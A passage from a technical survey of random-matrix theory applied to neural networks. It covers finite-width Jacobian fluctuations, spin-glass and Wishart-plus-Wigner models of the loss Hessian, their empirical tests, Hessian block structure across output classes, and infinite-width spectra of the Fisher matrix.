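If the width goes to infinity at fixed depth, $\beta$ goes to zero and the squared length converges to 1 for any fixed $v$, in agreement with $\chi^L=1$. If depth and width grow in proportion, $\beta$ stays constant and the squared length remains random however large the network is.

The ReLU networks in the CIFAR-10 experiment had 200 layers of 400 units, so $\beta$ was 2.5 for Gaussian weights. The mean squared length is still 1, but the median is $e^{-1.25}\approx0.29$. On the logarithmic scale, the interval within one standard deviation of the median runs from 0.06 to 1.4, a more than twentyfold range. The infinite-width answer therefore gets the average right but describes a typical network poorly. It is much closer for a network of 100 layers with 4,000 units, where $\beta=0.125$.

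The same calculation gives $2L/n$ for linear units with Gaussian weights and about $3L/n$ for ReLU units with orthogonal weights. Linear units with orthogonal weights have no fluctuation at any width. Orthogonal initialization therefore has an advantage at finite width that cannot be seen from the infinite-width spectrum alone.

*Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) gives the corresponding result for the network's output at a single input. When depth $L$ and width $n$ grow together with ratio $\gamma=L/n$, the output tends to a Gaussian variable times a log-normal one, whose logarithm has mean $-\frac54\gamma$ and variance $\frac54\gamma$. The logarithm of the squared log-normal factor therefore has mean $-\frac52\gamma$ and variance $5\gamma$, the same as above. In simulations, the output distribution becomes less Gaussian as depth increases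 but still follows this mixture.

When the layers differ in width, the sum of $1/n_l$ over the layers replaces $L/n$, as in *The Neural Covariance SDE* (2022). Narrow layers dominate this sum, so a single layer of 10 units adds as much to $\beta$ as a hundred layers of 1,000 units.

The ratio of depth to width affects more than gradient lengths. According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), all the leading finite-width effects are proportional to this ratio, and fluctuations can begin to dominate once the depth is comparable to the width. The corrections to the infinite-width result are then no longer small, so expanding in them fails. The joint limit of large depth and width remains largely open according to *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026), and for ReLU networks much less is known about multiple inputs than about a single input.

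Li and Nica (2021), in *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, proved that ReLU residual networks also become log-Gaussian when depth and width grow in proportion. In their simulations, the Gaussian limit described even basic properties of standard residual architectures poorly, while the log-Gaussian limit fitted them very well. The outcome changes if each layer's contribution shrinks suitably with depth, as in the calculation of Tarnowski and colleagues. *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* (2023) and *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) prove that the infinite-width and infinite-depth limits can then be taken in either order. A linear example makes this plausible. With weight variance $\sigma_w^2/(nL)$, one layer changes the squared length of $v$ by a random amount with variance about $4\sigma_w^2/(nL)$. Over $L$ layers these variances add up to about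 $4\sigma_w^2/n$, which goes to zero as the width grows, whatever the depth.

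## Random-matrix models of the Hessian

The weights in the Jacobian calculations are random, but the Hessian matters most at the points that training reaches, where the weights depend on the data in ways that nobody can write down. Researchers have therefore assumed a random-matrix model for the Hessian and then checked how well it fits.

Much of this work concerns critical points, where the gradient is zero. The index of a critical point is the number of negative eigenvalues of its Hessian, so a minimum has index 0 and a saddle point has a positive index. If saddle points occurred only at high loss and minima only at low loss, an algorithm that escapes saddle points would always end at a low loss.

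### The loss as a spin glass

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, set out to explain why large networks reach similar losses from different random starts. They take a ReLU network with one output and $p$ layers of weights. A ReLU unit either passes its input on or blocks it, so the output is a sum over all paths through the network:

$$f(x)=q\sum_{\gamma}x_\gamma A_\gamma\prod_{k=1}^{p}w_{\gamma,k}$$

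Here $x_\gamma$ is the input number at the start of path $\gamma$, and the $w_{\gamma,k}$ are the weights along the path. $A_\gamma$ is 1 if every unit on the path is on and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is a normalizing constant. This formula is exact. The assumptions come next:

- Each path has its own Gaussian input, independent of all the others. In a real network with two hidden layers of 100 units, 10,000 paths start from the same input number. Independence turns the output into a Gaussian random function of the weights.
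- Each path is on with the same probability, whatever the input. The on-off variables then average to a constant, which removes the ReLU from the problem.
- The network could do almost as well with far fewer distinct weights, and these weights occur evenly across the connections. Every product of $p$ weights then appears equally often in the sum.
- The weights lie on a sphere, which keeps the loss from falling forever.

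Two common losses, the absolute loss and the hinge loss, then reduce to the same function up to constants:

$$\mathcal L(w)=\Lambda^{-\frac{p-1}{2}}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_p=1}^{\Lambda}X_{i_1\cdots i_p}\,w_{i_1}\cdots w_{i_p},\qquad \frac1\Lambda\sum_{i=1}^{\Lambda}w_i^2=1$$

The $X$ are independent standard Gaussians and $\Lambda$ is the number of distinct weights. This function is the energy of the spherical $p$-spin glass, a model of a magnet whose spins point in irregular directions.

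The Hessian of this function is easy to find. Its second derivatives along the sphere are Gaussian and, apart from symmetry, independent, with variance $p(p-1)/\Lambda$, so they form a matrix with a semicircle spectrum. The curvature of the sphere adds the same number to every eigenvalue. That number is $-pu$, where $u=\mathcal L/\Lambda$ is the loss per weight. The spectrum is therefore a semicircle with its centre at $-pu$ and radius $2\sqrt{p(p-1)}$. At $u=0$ half the eigenvalues are negative. The whole semicircle lies above zero only if

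$$u<-E_\infty,\qquad E_\infty=2\sqrt{\frac{p-1}{p}}$$

Choromanska and colleagues call this level the energy barrier. Earlier results on spin glasses count the critical points of each index below it. For three layers of weights, these formulas give a lowest loss per weight of about −1.657. From there up to −1.653, practically all critical points are minima. Above −1.653, saddle points of index 1 also appear, then saddle points of index 2, and so on up to the barrier at −1.633. Above the barrier, practically every critical point has many negative eigenvalues. Practically all minima are thus within about 1.5% of the lowest loss. Choromanska and colleagues conjecture that stochastic gradient descent ends between the lowest loss and the barrier, and that the minima there are about equally good on test data.

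Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer of 25 to 500 units on shrunken images of handwritten digits. The final losses varied less as the width grew, as they did in simulated spin glasses. At the solutions, at most about 1% of the Hessian's eigenvalues were negative. To check the assumption about distinct weights, they restricted each weight to three values, and accuracy fell by less than 2.5%.

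But these experiments hardly test the effect of depth. A network with one hidden layer has two layers of weights, which corresponds to $p=2$, where the spin-glass loss is a quadratic form. Its critical points on the sphere are the eigenvectors of a matrix, and its only minima are one eigenvector and its negative, both global. The spin-glass model has many minima with nearly equal loss only for $p\ge3$, so the similar losses of these networks must have some other cause.

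Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, described the assumptions as "possibly unrealistic" and asked which ones a proof could drop. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) partly answers the question by proving that every local minimum of a deep nonlinear network is global and that every other critical point is a saddle point, but the proof keeps the independence assumption. The result holds without that assumption only for deep linear networks.

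Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, extended the spin-glass derivation from ReLU to any activation function that a piecewise-linear function with a few pieces approximates well. They found almost the same layers of critical points at the same losses, and the activation function changed only the finer details of the count of critical points. They point out that the result is therefore not specific to ReLU, but also that the theory barely responds to a design choice that matters in practice.

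They also tested whether units switch on independently of the data. If so, every unit would be on for about the same share of inputs. The shares were close together in a fully connected ReLU network with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The shares varied widely when the inputs were images, and also after training to at least 97% accuracy. The assumption therefore fails most clearly in trained networks, which are the ones the theory is about.

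The semicircle is also wrong for trained networks, whose Hessians have outliers and many eigenvalues near zero. Granziol, who compared such predictions with large trained networks, also objects to the layered picture. However, *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning* (2021) reports that the spacings between neighbouring eigenvalues do resemble those of a random matrix.

### Adding a Wishart and a Wigner matrix

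The spin-glass Hessian has no trace of the split into a Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ and a residual matrix $E$. Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, model the two parts separately and then add them. Their spectrum depends on two numbers. One is the ratio $c$ of parameters to data, where the data count is the number of samples times the number of outputs, so that $c$ is the ratio of the two dimensions of the parameter Jacobian. The other is the loss $\varepsilon$, half the mean squared output error. They make four primary assumptions:

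1. $G$ and $E$ are freely independent. This lets them add the two R-transforms.
2. The output errors are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $2\varepsilon$. This lets a single number set the size of $E$. Each entry of the gradient also becomes an average of many independent terms with mean zero, so it vanishes as the data grow. This is how critical points enter the model.
3. The input data are independent standard Gaussians.
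4. The weights are independent standard Gaussians. Together with Gaussian data, this fixes the statistics of all the derivatives without reference to any dataset or training method.

These four do not yet give a closed formula, because the entries of the Jacobian share factors. The secondary assumption removes this difficulty by treating the entries of the Jacobian and of $E$ as independent Gaussians themselves. $G$ is then a Wishart matrix, the sample covariance matrix of Gaussian data, which has a Marchenko-Pastur spectrum. $E$ is a Wigner matrix, a symmetric matrix with independent entries, which has a semicircle spectrum. With the scale of the derivatives set to 1, the R-transforms are

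$$R_G(g)=\frac{1}{1-cg},\qquad R_E(g)=2\varepsilon g$$

The variance of the semicircle is $2\varepsilon$ because $E$ is linear in the errors. Adding the two and using $R(g)+1/g=z$ gives

$$\frac1g+\frac{1}{1-cg}+2\varepsilon g=z$$

Multiplying out the fractions turns this into a cubic equation:

$$2\varepsilon c\,g^3-(2\varepsilon+cz)\,g^2+(z+c-1)\,g-1=0$$

For each real $z$ inside the spectrum, the cubic has a pair of complex solutions, which give the density through the Stieltjes transform $s=-g$. At zero loss the cubic term drops out, leaving the Marchenko-Pastur law. As the loss grows, the semicircle widens this density and pushes its lower edge toward and then below zero. At very high loss the semicircle dominates and half the eigenvalues are negative.

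### The loss at which negative eigenvalues appear

The lower edge follows from the same equation. Below the spectrum $s$ is real and positive, and

$$z=\frac{1}{1+cs}-\frac1s-2\varepsilon s$$

As $z$ rises from $-\infty$, $s$ rises from zero, until $z$ reaches the maximum of the right-hand side. Past that point no real solution continues the curve, so this maximum is the lower edge. The critical loss $\varepsilon_c$ is the one at which the maximum equals zero. This requires both $z=0$ and $dz/ds=0$, and eliminating $\varepsilon$ from the two conditions leaves a quadratic equation for $v=cs$:

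$$2(1-c)v^2+(1-4c)v-2c=0$$

At $c=\frac14$ the middle term vanishes, so we can finish by hand. We get $v=1/\sqrt3$ and $s=4/\sqrt3\approx2.31$. The condition $dz/ds=0$ then gives

$$2\varepsilon_c=\frac1{s^2}-\frac{c}{(1+cs)^2}\approx0.1875-0.1005=0.0870$$

so $\varepsilon_c\approx0.0435$. For any $c$ up to 1 the solution is

$$\varepsilon_c=\frac1{16}\Big(1-20c-8c^2+(1+8c)^{3/2}\Big)$$

Below this loss the bulk of the model's spectrum has no negative eigenvalues, so every critical point is a minimum, unless there are a few negative eigenvalues outside the bulk, too few to show in the density. When data far outnumber parameters, $c$ is close to zero, the Marchenko-Pastur law narrows to a spike at 1, and the Hessian's spectrum is again close to a shifted semicircle, as in the spin glass. The threshold is then close to $\frac18$. When there are more parameters than data, $G$ has zero eigenvalues,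 and any nonzero loss makes some of the Hessian's eigenvalues negative. The threshold is zero for all $c\ge1$, which includes many modern networks.

Free independence raises this threshold substantially. At $c=\frac14$ the smallest eigenvalue of $G$ is 0.25 and that of $E$ is $-2\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. If the flattest direction of $G$ were also the most negative direction of $E$, these eigenvalues would sum to zero at a loss of only 0.0078. Under free independence the directions do not line up, and the first negative eigenvalues appear at a loss more than five times as high.

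Just above the threshold, the lower edge lies below zero by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon-\varepsilon_c$. The density near the edge grows like the square root of the distance from it. The area below zero, which is the share of negative eigenvalues, therefore grows like the distance to the power 3/2:

$$\alpha\approx\alpha_0(c)\left(\frac{\varepsilon-\varepsilon_c}{\varepsilon_c}\right)^{3/2}$$

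At $c=\frac14$ the constant $\alpha_0$ is about 0.075. About 0.24% of the eigenvalues are negative when the loss is 10% above the threshold, and about 1.9% when it is 40% above.

The exponent does not depend on $E$ being a Wigner matrix. A Wigner matrix is a poor model of $E$ for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, because the second derivative of a ReLU is zero almost everywhere. The only second derivatives that remain are between a hidden weight and an output weight, so $E$ consists of two off-diagonal blocks, each the transpose of the other. Pennington models these blocks with a product of two random matrices and finds the same behaviour near the threshold. The derivation suggests this result, since it requires only a square-root edge that moves steadily through zero.

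### Testing the model

Pennington and Bahri tested for free independence by computing $G$ and $E$ for actual networks and rotating $E$ by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$. They then compared the spectrum of $G+QEQ^\top$ with that of the true Hessian. Pennington reports good agreement throughout training, especially near the end.

The test uses the measured spectra of $G$ and $E$, so it checks free independence separately from the other assumptions. But $E$ shrinks as the errors do, and late in training under squared loss it may be so small that $G + E$ has nearly the spectrum of $G$ however $E$ is rotated. Good agreement near the end of training is therefore weaker evidence for free independence than good agreement early on. The test also compares densities, so it is a weak check on the few largest eigenvalues.

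The Wishart assumption fit less well, because the spectrum of $G$ that Pennington and Bahri measured has a heavy tail of large eigenvalues, whereas the Marchenko-Pastur law has a sharp upper edge. The model therefore cannot predict the sharpness of a trained network. The mismatch matters less for the index, which depends on the lower end of the spectrum.

To test the link between loss and index, they ran about 50,000 searches for critical points in tanh networks with 16 units, using random data for the networks to memorize. Ordinary training would rarely stop at a saddle point, so they searched with a heuristic that is attracted to them. They recorded each critical point's index and loss, then averaged the loss over all points with the same index. The 3/2 power law fitted well for small indices.

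The threshold did not. Pennington and Bahri found that the loss of the minima follows $\frac12(1-c)^2$ closely, so the fitted threshold vanishes quadratically as $c$ approaches 1. The formula from the cubic vanishes like $\frac{2}{27}(1-c)^3$. The units of the theory are a matter of convention, so only the shape of the curves is comparable. Relative to the value at $c=0$, they fall off as follows:

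| Parameters per data point, $c$ | Predicted threshold | Fit, $(1-c)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.010 | 0.063 |
| 0.9 | 0.0006 | 0.010 |

Almost any model with a square-root edge would have predicted the exponent correctly. The threshold depends on the actual matrices, and the model's prediction for it is off by a factor that grows without limit as $c$ approaches 1. Pennington and Bahri did not explain the quadratic law.

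One possible cause is the assumption that the errors are independent of the Jacobian. At a true critical point the gradient $\frac1N J^\top r$ is exactly zero, so the error vector $r$ must be perpendicular to every column of $J$. With half as many parameters as data ($c=1/2$), this generally rules out half of the directions in which the errors could point. Near $c=1$ it rules out almost all of them, so the errors cannot be independent of the Jacobian. The model makes each entry of the gradient small, but the squared length of the whole gradient stays near $2\varepsilon c$ in the model's units. The model therefore describes points that are not quite critical, and they are furthest from critical when $c$ is large.

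### A Hessian without the free sum

For a model with a single unit, the spectrum of the Hessian can be derived without free independence. Liao and Mahoney (2021), in *Hessian Eigenspectra of More Realistic Nonlinear Models*, do this for losses of the form $\ell(y,w\cdot x)$. The label $y$ may depend at random on $w_*\cdot x$, where $w_*$ is the true parameter vector. Logistic regression is one example. Another is phase retrieval, where $y=(w_*\cdot x)^2$ and the task is to recover a signal from squared measurements. The Hessian is

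$$H=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N g_n\,x_nx_n^\top,\qquad g_n=\frac{\partial^2\ell(y_n,h)}{\partial h^2}\bigg|_{h=w\cdot x_n}$$

This formula shows why a free sum can go wrong. In phase retrieval with loss $\frac14(y-h^2)^2$, the curvature of one sample is $3h^2-y$. The Gauss-Newton matrix contributes $2h^2$ and the residual matrix contributes $h^2-y$. Both terms multiply the same matrix $x_nx_n^\top$, so the eigenvectors of the Gauss-Newton and residual matrices are closely related.

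A simplified case illustrates the size of the error. Suppose that the Gauss-Newton part gives every sample a weight of 1, the residual part adds 1 or −1 with equal probability, and there are four samples per parameter. Half the samples then have a total weight of 2 and the others have none. The true Hessian is a sample covariance matrix with eigenvalues between 0.09 and 2.91. If we wrongly treat the two parts as freely independent and add their R-transforms, we get a lower edge of −0.37, and so negative eigenvalues that the true Hessian doesn't have.

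Liao and Mahoney avoid the problem by keeping the weights $g_n$ together. For uncorrelated Gaussian inputs with mean zero, with $c$ the ratio of parameters to samples, the Stieltjes transform solves

$$s(z)=\frac{1}{\mathbb E\!\left[\dfrac{g}{1+c\,g\,s(z)}\right]-z}$$

If $g$ is always 1, this is the equation of the Marchenko-Pastur law. The weights $g_n$ depend on the inputs $x_n$, but only through $w\cdot x_n$ and $w_*\cdot x_n$. The components of $x_n$ in all other directions are independent of $g_n$, and two directions out of many do not affect the eigenvalue density. The same reasoning justified free independence for the Jacobian of a random network.

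The spectrum now depends on the loss function, the labels and the data. Liao and Mahoney check this on simulated data, mostly with 800 parameters and 6,000 samples:

- With logistic loss, $g$ is at most $\frac14$ and varies little, so the spectrum looks like a rescaled Marchenko-Pastur law, although it is not exactly one.
- With exponential loss on the same labels, $g$ has no upper limit, and neither do the eigenvalues.
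- In phase retrieval, a large share of the eigenvalues is negative. One eigenvalue also seems to stand apart at the top, but this is an effect of finite size, and the bulk swallows it as the problem grows.
- If half the input directions have variance 1 and the other half variance 4, the logistic spectrum splits into two bulks. With variances 1 and 2 it stays in one piece.

Any change to the loss, the labels or the input covariance therefore spoils the close fit of the Marchenko-Pastur law to logistic regression.

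One of the two kinds of outlier comes from the data. If the inputs have a mean $\mu$ with squared length $\rho$ and the weights are zero, an outlier appears once $\rho$ exceeds $\sqrt c$. Its position is the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché value for a planted variance of $1+\rho$, multiplied by $\frac14$, the curvature of the logistic loss at zero. With $c=\frac14$ and $\rho=0.8$, the outlier lies at 0.591 and the edge of the bulk at 0.5625.

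The other kind of outlier comes from the model itself and needs no structure in the data. In logistic regression, samples with a large $|w\cdot x|$ have low curvature because their predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The Hessian is therefore flatter along $w$, and an outlier can appear below the bulk. As $w$ grows, this eigenvalue first separates from the bulk and then merges with it again. Its eigenvector keeps turning toward $w$ throughout, so the gap between the eigenvalue and the bulk is a poor guide to how closely the eigenvector aligns with $w$.

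The theorem is exact, but it covers only one unit, Gaussian inputs, and a vector $w$ that is independent of the training data. Liao and Mahoney conjecture that the Gaussian assumption is unnecessary. They also expect the method to extend to some weights that depend on the data through a simple formula, such as the least-squares solution. Weights from a long training run have no such formula. Liao and Mahoney describe extending the method to multilayer networks as challenging.

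### Blocks and the number of classes

A matrix of independent entries also leaves out which parameters belong to which unit. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the Hessian into blocks, one for each pair of hidden units or pair of outputs, and compares the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of the off-diagonal blocks with that of the diagonal ones. If the off-diagonal blocks are small, a training method can treat each unit's parameters separately, which may be why methods such as Shampoo and Muon work well.

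Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer and $K$ outputs under squared loss, and write $a_{ki}$ for the weight from hidden unit $i$ to output $k$. Up to a constant factor, the block for units $i$ and $j$ is

$$\Big(\sum_{k=1}^K a_{ki}a_{kj}\Big)\cdot\frac1N\sum_{n}\phi'(w_i\cdot x_n)\,\phi'(w_j\cdot x_n)\,x_nx_n^\top$$

For $i=j$ the sum over outputs has $K$ positive terms. For $i\ne j$ the terms have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving something of order $\sqrt K$. The ratio of the two therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$. Dong and colleagues prove this at random initialization, with Gaussian data and a fixed number of hidden units, as the input dimension and the number of samples grow in a fixed ratio $\gamma$. Their limits give a ratio of

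$$\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sqrt{\frac{1+4\gamma}{4(1+2\gamma)}}$$

for large $K$. With as many samples as input dimensions, this is about 6% for 100 classes and 0.6% for 10,000. A language model has one class for each item in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000.

A Jacobian with independent entries would give $\sqrt{\gamma/K}$ for the same ratio, so the model of Pennington and Bahri has the right dependence on the number of classes but the wrong dependence on the amount of data. As the number of samples grows, $\gamma$ goes to zero, and with independent entries the off-diagonal blocks would disappear. In the actual network the ratio stays at $1/(2\sqrt K)$ however much data there is, because every sample passes through the same output weights.

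For the output layer, the off-diagonal blocks are exactly zero under squared loss. Under cross-entropy, the ratio of off-diagonal to diagonal blocks falls as $1/K$, which is faster than in the hidden layer. At initialization every class has a probability near $1/K$, so a diagonal block has a factor of about $\frac1K(1-\frac1K)$ and an off-diagonal block has a factor of about $\frac1{K^2}$.

The proof is again difficult because the softmax probabilities depend on the inputs they multiply. Dong and colleagues interpolate between the inputs inside the probabilities and an independent copy, and prove that this changes the Stieltjes transform by order $1/\sqrt N$. The known generalization of the Marchenko-Pastur law then applies.

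These results correct an older explanation. Collobert reported the block pattern in 2004 for a two-class problem and attributed it to the cross-entropy loss, because the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, shrinks during training. Dong and colleagues point out that with two classes this factor multiplies the diagonal and off-diagonal blocks alike, so it cannot explain the difference between them. In their experiments with Gaussian clusters, networks with two classes had no clear blocks, while networks with 500 classes had them under both losses, regardless of the number of clusters in the data. The pattern that Collobert saw with two classes under cross-entropy remains unexplained.

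The theorem does not cover training, but Dong and colleagues also computed the full Hessian of a network with 8 hidden units, 500 inputs and 500 classes while they trained it to convergence. The blocks within each layer remained visible throughout. Under cross-entropy, the blocks that couple the two layers were striped at the start, and the stripes faded during training. They attribute the stripes to a term proportional to the output errors, so it disappears as the network fits its labels.

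Even when the off-diagonal blocks are small, some eigenvalues of the Hessian can be far from those of the block-diagonal matrix. In a linear classifier with softmax outputs, adding the same vector to the weights of all $K$ classes leaves every probability unchanged, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue for each such direction. Each off-diagonal block is only about $1/K$ as large as a diagonal block, but together they cancel it completely along these directions. Only one eigenvalue in $K$ is affected, so the spectral density hardly changes, but a method that keeps only the diagonal blocks would assign these flat directions about as much curvature as the rest.

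## Infinite-width calculations of the Fisher matrix

The models in the previous section replace the entries of the parameter Jacobian with independent Gaussians. If the weights are random, we can keep the actual entries, including the factors they share, and still calculate much about the Fisher matrix. Two groups did this in 2018 and got results that look contradictory. In *The Spectrum of the Fisher Information Matrix of a Single-Hidden-Layer Neural Network*, Pennington and Worah found that the spectrum settles into a fixed interval as the network gets wider. In *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, Karakida, Akaho and Amari found that the mean eigenvalue shrinks like 1/width while the largest grows in proportion to width.

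Both are right, but they make different choices about the outputs, inputs, biases and activation function. The biases and activation function determine whether a growing eigenvalue appears. Both use the squared loss, for which the Fisher matrix equals the Gauss-Newton matrix.

### A bounded spectrum for one hidden layer

The network of Pennington and Worah has $n$ inputs, $n$ hidden units, $n$ outputs and no biases:

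$$f(x)=V\phi(Wx)$$

The entries of $W$ and $V$ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $1/n$. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the Fisher matrix averages over all possible inputs instead of a training set. It has $2n^2$ rows. The activation function must average to zero over a standard Gaussian variable $\xi$, so a ReLU qualifies only after we subtract a constant from it. The activation function then affects the spectrum only through three numbers:

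$$A=\mathbb E[\phi(\xi)^2],\qquad B=\mathbb E[\phi'(\xi)^2],\qquad \zeta=\big(\mathbb E[\phi'(\xi)]\big)^2$$

They satisfy $\zeta\le A\le B$, and all three are equal only if $\phi$ is linear.

To see where these numbers come from, take two weights that lead from hidden units $i$ and $j$ to the same output. Their entry in the Fisher matrix is the average of $\phi(h_i)\phi(h_j)$ over inputs, where $h_i=w_i\cdot x$. For $i=j$ this is $A$. For $i\ne j$ the correlation between $h_i$ and $h_j$ is $w_i\cdot w_j$, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$, and the average is $\zeta\,w_i\cdot w_j$ plus smaller terms. So the block for the output weights consists of $n$ copies of

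$$(A-\zeta)I+\zeta\,WW^\top$$

The eigenvalues of $WW^\top$ follow the Marchenko-Pastur law with ratio $c=1$ and fill the interval from 0 to 4, so the eigenvalues of this block run from $A-\zeta$ to $A+3\zeta$. Similarly, the block for the hidden weights consists of copies of $(B-\zeta)I+\zeta V^\top V$, with eigenvalues from $B-\zeta$ to $B+3\zeta$.

The two layers also interact. Pennington and Worah handle this by calculating the trace of every power of the full matrix, and they obtain a double integral for the Stieltjes transform. The integral is equivalent to a short recipe. Draw two numbers $s$ and $t$ independently from the Marchenko-Pastur law with $c=1$, and take both eigenvalues of

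$$\begin{pmatrix}B-\zeta+\zeta s&\zeta\sqrt{st}\\ \zeta\sqrt{st}&A-\zeta+\zeta t\end{pmatrix}$$

Repeating this many times gives the limiting density. Its lower edge is at $A-\zeta$, and its upper edge comes from $s=t=4$:

$$\lambda_{\max}=\tfrac12\Big(A+B+6\zeta+\sqrt{(B-A)^2+64\zeta^2}\Big)$$

The density also has two sharp peaks, at $A-\zeta$ and $B-\zeta$, because the Marchenko-Pastur density with $c=1$ is infinite at zero. Pennington and Worah describe the peaks as delta functions, meaning that a fixed share of the eigenvalues equals exactly these values. But for nonlinear networks, the recipe gives a density that only diverges like an inverse square root there.

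To compare activation functions, Pennington and Worah use the mean squared eigenvalue $m_2$ divided by the square of the mean $m_1$. It equals 1 if all eigenvalues are the same, and it grows as they spread out:

$$\frac{m_2}{m_1^2}=\frac{2(A^2+B^2+4\zeta^2)}{(A+B)^2}$$

The table scales each function so that $A=1$.

| Activation function | $B$ | $\zeta$ | Peaks | Upper edge | $m_2/m_1^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
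| Linear | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Error function | 1.226 | 0.914 | 0.086 and 0.312 | 7.51 | 2.36 |
| Shifted ReLU | 1.467 | 0.733 | 0.267 and 0.733 | 6.38 | 1.74 |
| Best possible | 1.923 | 0.077 | 0.923 and 1.846 | 2.25 | 1.11 |

In the worst case, the linear network, half the eigenvalues are exactly zero because replacing $W$ with $GW$ and $V$ with $VG^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $G$, leaves the function unchanged. In every nonlinear network, the limiting density lies entirely above zero. This result requires averaging over all inputs. With $N$ samples the rank is at most $Nn$, so some eigenvalues are always zero when $N < 2n$.

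The best function is $(x+\sqrt6(x^2-1))/\sqrt{13}$, which is mostly quadratic. Pennington and Worah warn that it may be too unstable for real networks because it grows so fast for large inputs.

Simulated networks of width 128, which have 32,768 parameters, closely match the predicted density for both the linear function and the error function, except at the low end of the spectrum. In error-function networks of width 16 to 128, the density of eigenvalues below about 0.5 approaches the limit slowly, and these eigenvalues determine the speed of late training. A result about the density does not rule out a few outliers beyond the upper edge.

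### The one-step test

To check whether the ratio $m_2/m_1^2$ matters for training, Pennington and Worah gave a network of width 128 the same random weights as a "teacher" network that generated the targets. They then added a little noise to the targets, so that the weights were slightly wrong, and used 131,072 samples to measure how much a single gradient step of the best possible size lowered the loss. The loss reduction closely followed the predicted ratio for two families of activation functions, one based on the ReLU and one on the error function.

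This agreement is less surprising than it looks. Suppose the output errors $r$ are random noise with variance $\varepsilon^2$. A step of size $\eta$ changes them to about $r-\eta JJ^\top r$, and with the best $\eta$ the loss falls by

$$\frac12\,\frac{\lVert J^\top r\rVert^4}{\lVert JJ^\top r\rVert^2}\;\approx\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\frac{(\operatorname{tr}JJ^\top)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(JJ^\top)^2}\;=\;\frac{\varepsilon^2P}{2}\,\frac{m_1^2}{m_2}$$

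where $P$ is the number of parameters. For noise of variance $10^{-6}$ and a ratio of 1.2 the formula gives 0.0137, and the measured reductions in the ReLU family were about 0.013. So the test confirms that the first two moments are accurate at width 128. It says little about longer training, in which the individual eigenvalues matter more than their first two moments.

The most doubtful assumption is that the weights are random. In the reviews NIPS published with the paper (2018), one reviewer suspected that the weights stop being Gaussian with mean zero after very little training. Another objected that the paper had no simulations in which the assumptions fail. The one-step test does not address either objection, because it uses random weights.

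### An eigenvalue that grows with the width

*Universal Statistics* treats networks of any depth. Let there be $L$ layers of weights, with $n$ units in the input and in every hidden layer. The number of outputs $K$ is fixed. The weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/n$, the biases have variance $\sigma_b^2$, and the Fisher matrix averages over $N$ samples with independent standard Gaussian entries. (The paper also allows layers of different widths.)

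The derivative of an output with respect to one weight is a product of two factors. One is the activation $x_j$ of the unit at which the connection starts, and the other is the backpropagated signal $\delta_i$ at the unit where it ends. The inner product of the gradients for two inputs is therefore a sum over layers of

$$\Big(\sum_i\delta_i\delta_i'\Big)\Big(\sum_jx_jx_j'\Big)$$

In a wide network both sums are close to fixed values, which follow from recursions like the one for the signal variance. Let $\hat q_l$ be the mean squared activation in layer $l$, and $\hat r_l$ the mean product of activations for two different inputs. Let $\tilde q_l$ and $\tilde r_l$ be the corresponding sums for the backpropagated signals. Everything then depends on two constants:

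$$\kappa_1=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=1}^L\tilde q_l\,\hat q_{l-1},\qquad \kappa_2=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=1}^L\tilde r_l\,\hat r_{l-1}$$

For a single output, the Fisher matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as an $N\times N$ matrix with $(L-1)\kappa_1n/N$ on the diagonal and about $(L-1)\kappa_2n/N$ everywhere else. Such a matrix is easy to diagonalize. The vector of all ones is one eigenvector, and it has the largest eigenvalue. The other $N-1$ eigenvalues are all equal, at $(L-1)(\kappa_1-\kappa_2)n/N$. With $K$ outputs we get $K$ nearly separate copies. For large $n$ the theorems state:

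$$\text{mean}\approx\frac{K\kappa_1}{n},\qquad \text{mean square}\approx(L-1)K\Big(\frac{N-1}{N}\kappa_2^2+\frac{\kappa_1^2}{N}\Big)$$

$$\lambda_{\max}\approx(L-1)\Big(\frac{N-1}{N}\kappa_2+\frac{\kappa_1}{N}\Big)n$$

So most eigenvalues are close to zero, and a few are very large. Of the roughly $(L-1)n^2$ eigenvalues, the number above any fixed threshold grows at most in proportion to $n$.

The signals $\delta_i$ travel back through the same weights that produced the activations, so the two are not independent. In the original proof, Karakida, Akaho and Amari follow earlier work on signal propagation and assume that the backward pass uses an independently drawn copy of the weights. Karakida and colleagues later note that Yang proved the recursions without this assumption, provided the derivative of the activation function grows no faster than a polynomial.

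A ReLU network with one hidden layer, one output, no biases and $\sigma_w^2=2$ can be worked out by hand. The mean squared activation is 1 in both the input and the hidden layer, and $\tilde q_1=\tilde q_2=1$, so $\kappa_1=2$. Two different random inputs have an overlap near zero, so the hidden weights contribute nothing to $\kappa_2$. The output weights do contribute. A hidden unit receives a Gaussian signal with variance 2, and its average activation is $1/\sqrt\pi\approx0.56$. For two unrelated inputs the average product is the square of this, so $\kappa_2=1/\pi$ and

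$$\lambda_{\max}\approx n\left(\frac{1}{\pi}\cdot\frac{N-1}{N}+\frac2N\right)\;\to\;\frac n\pi\quad\text{for many samples}$$

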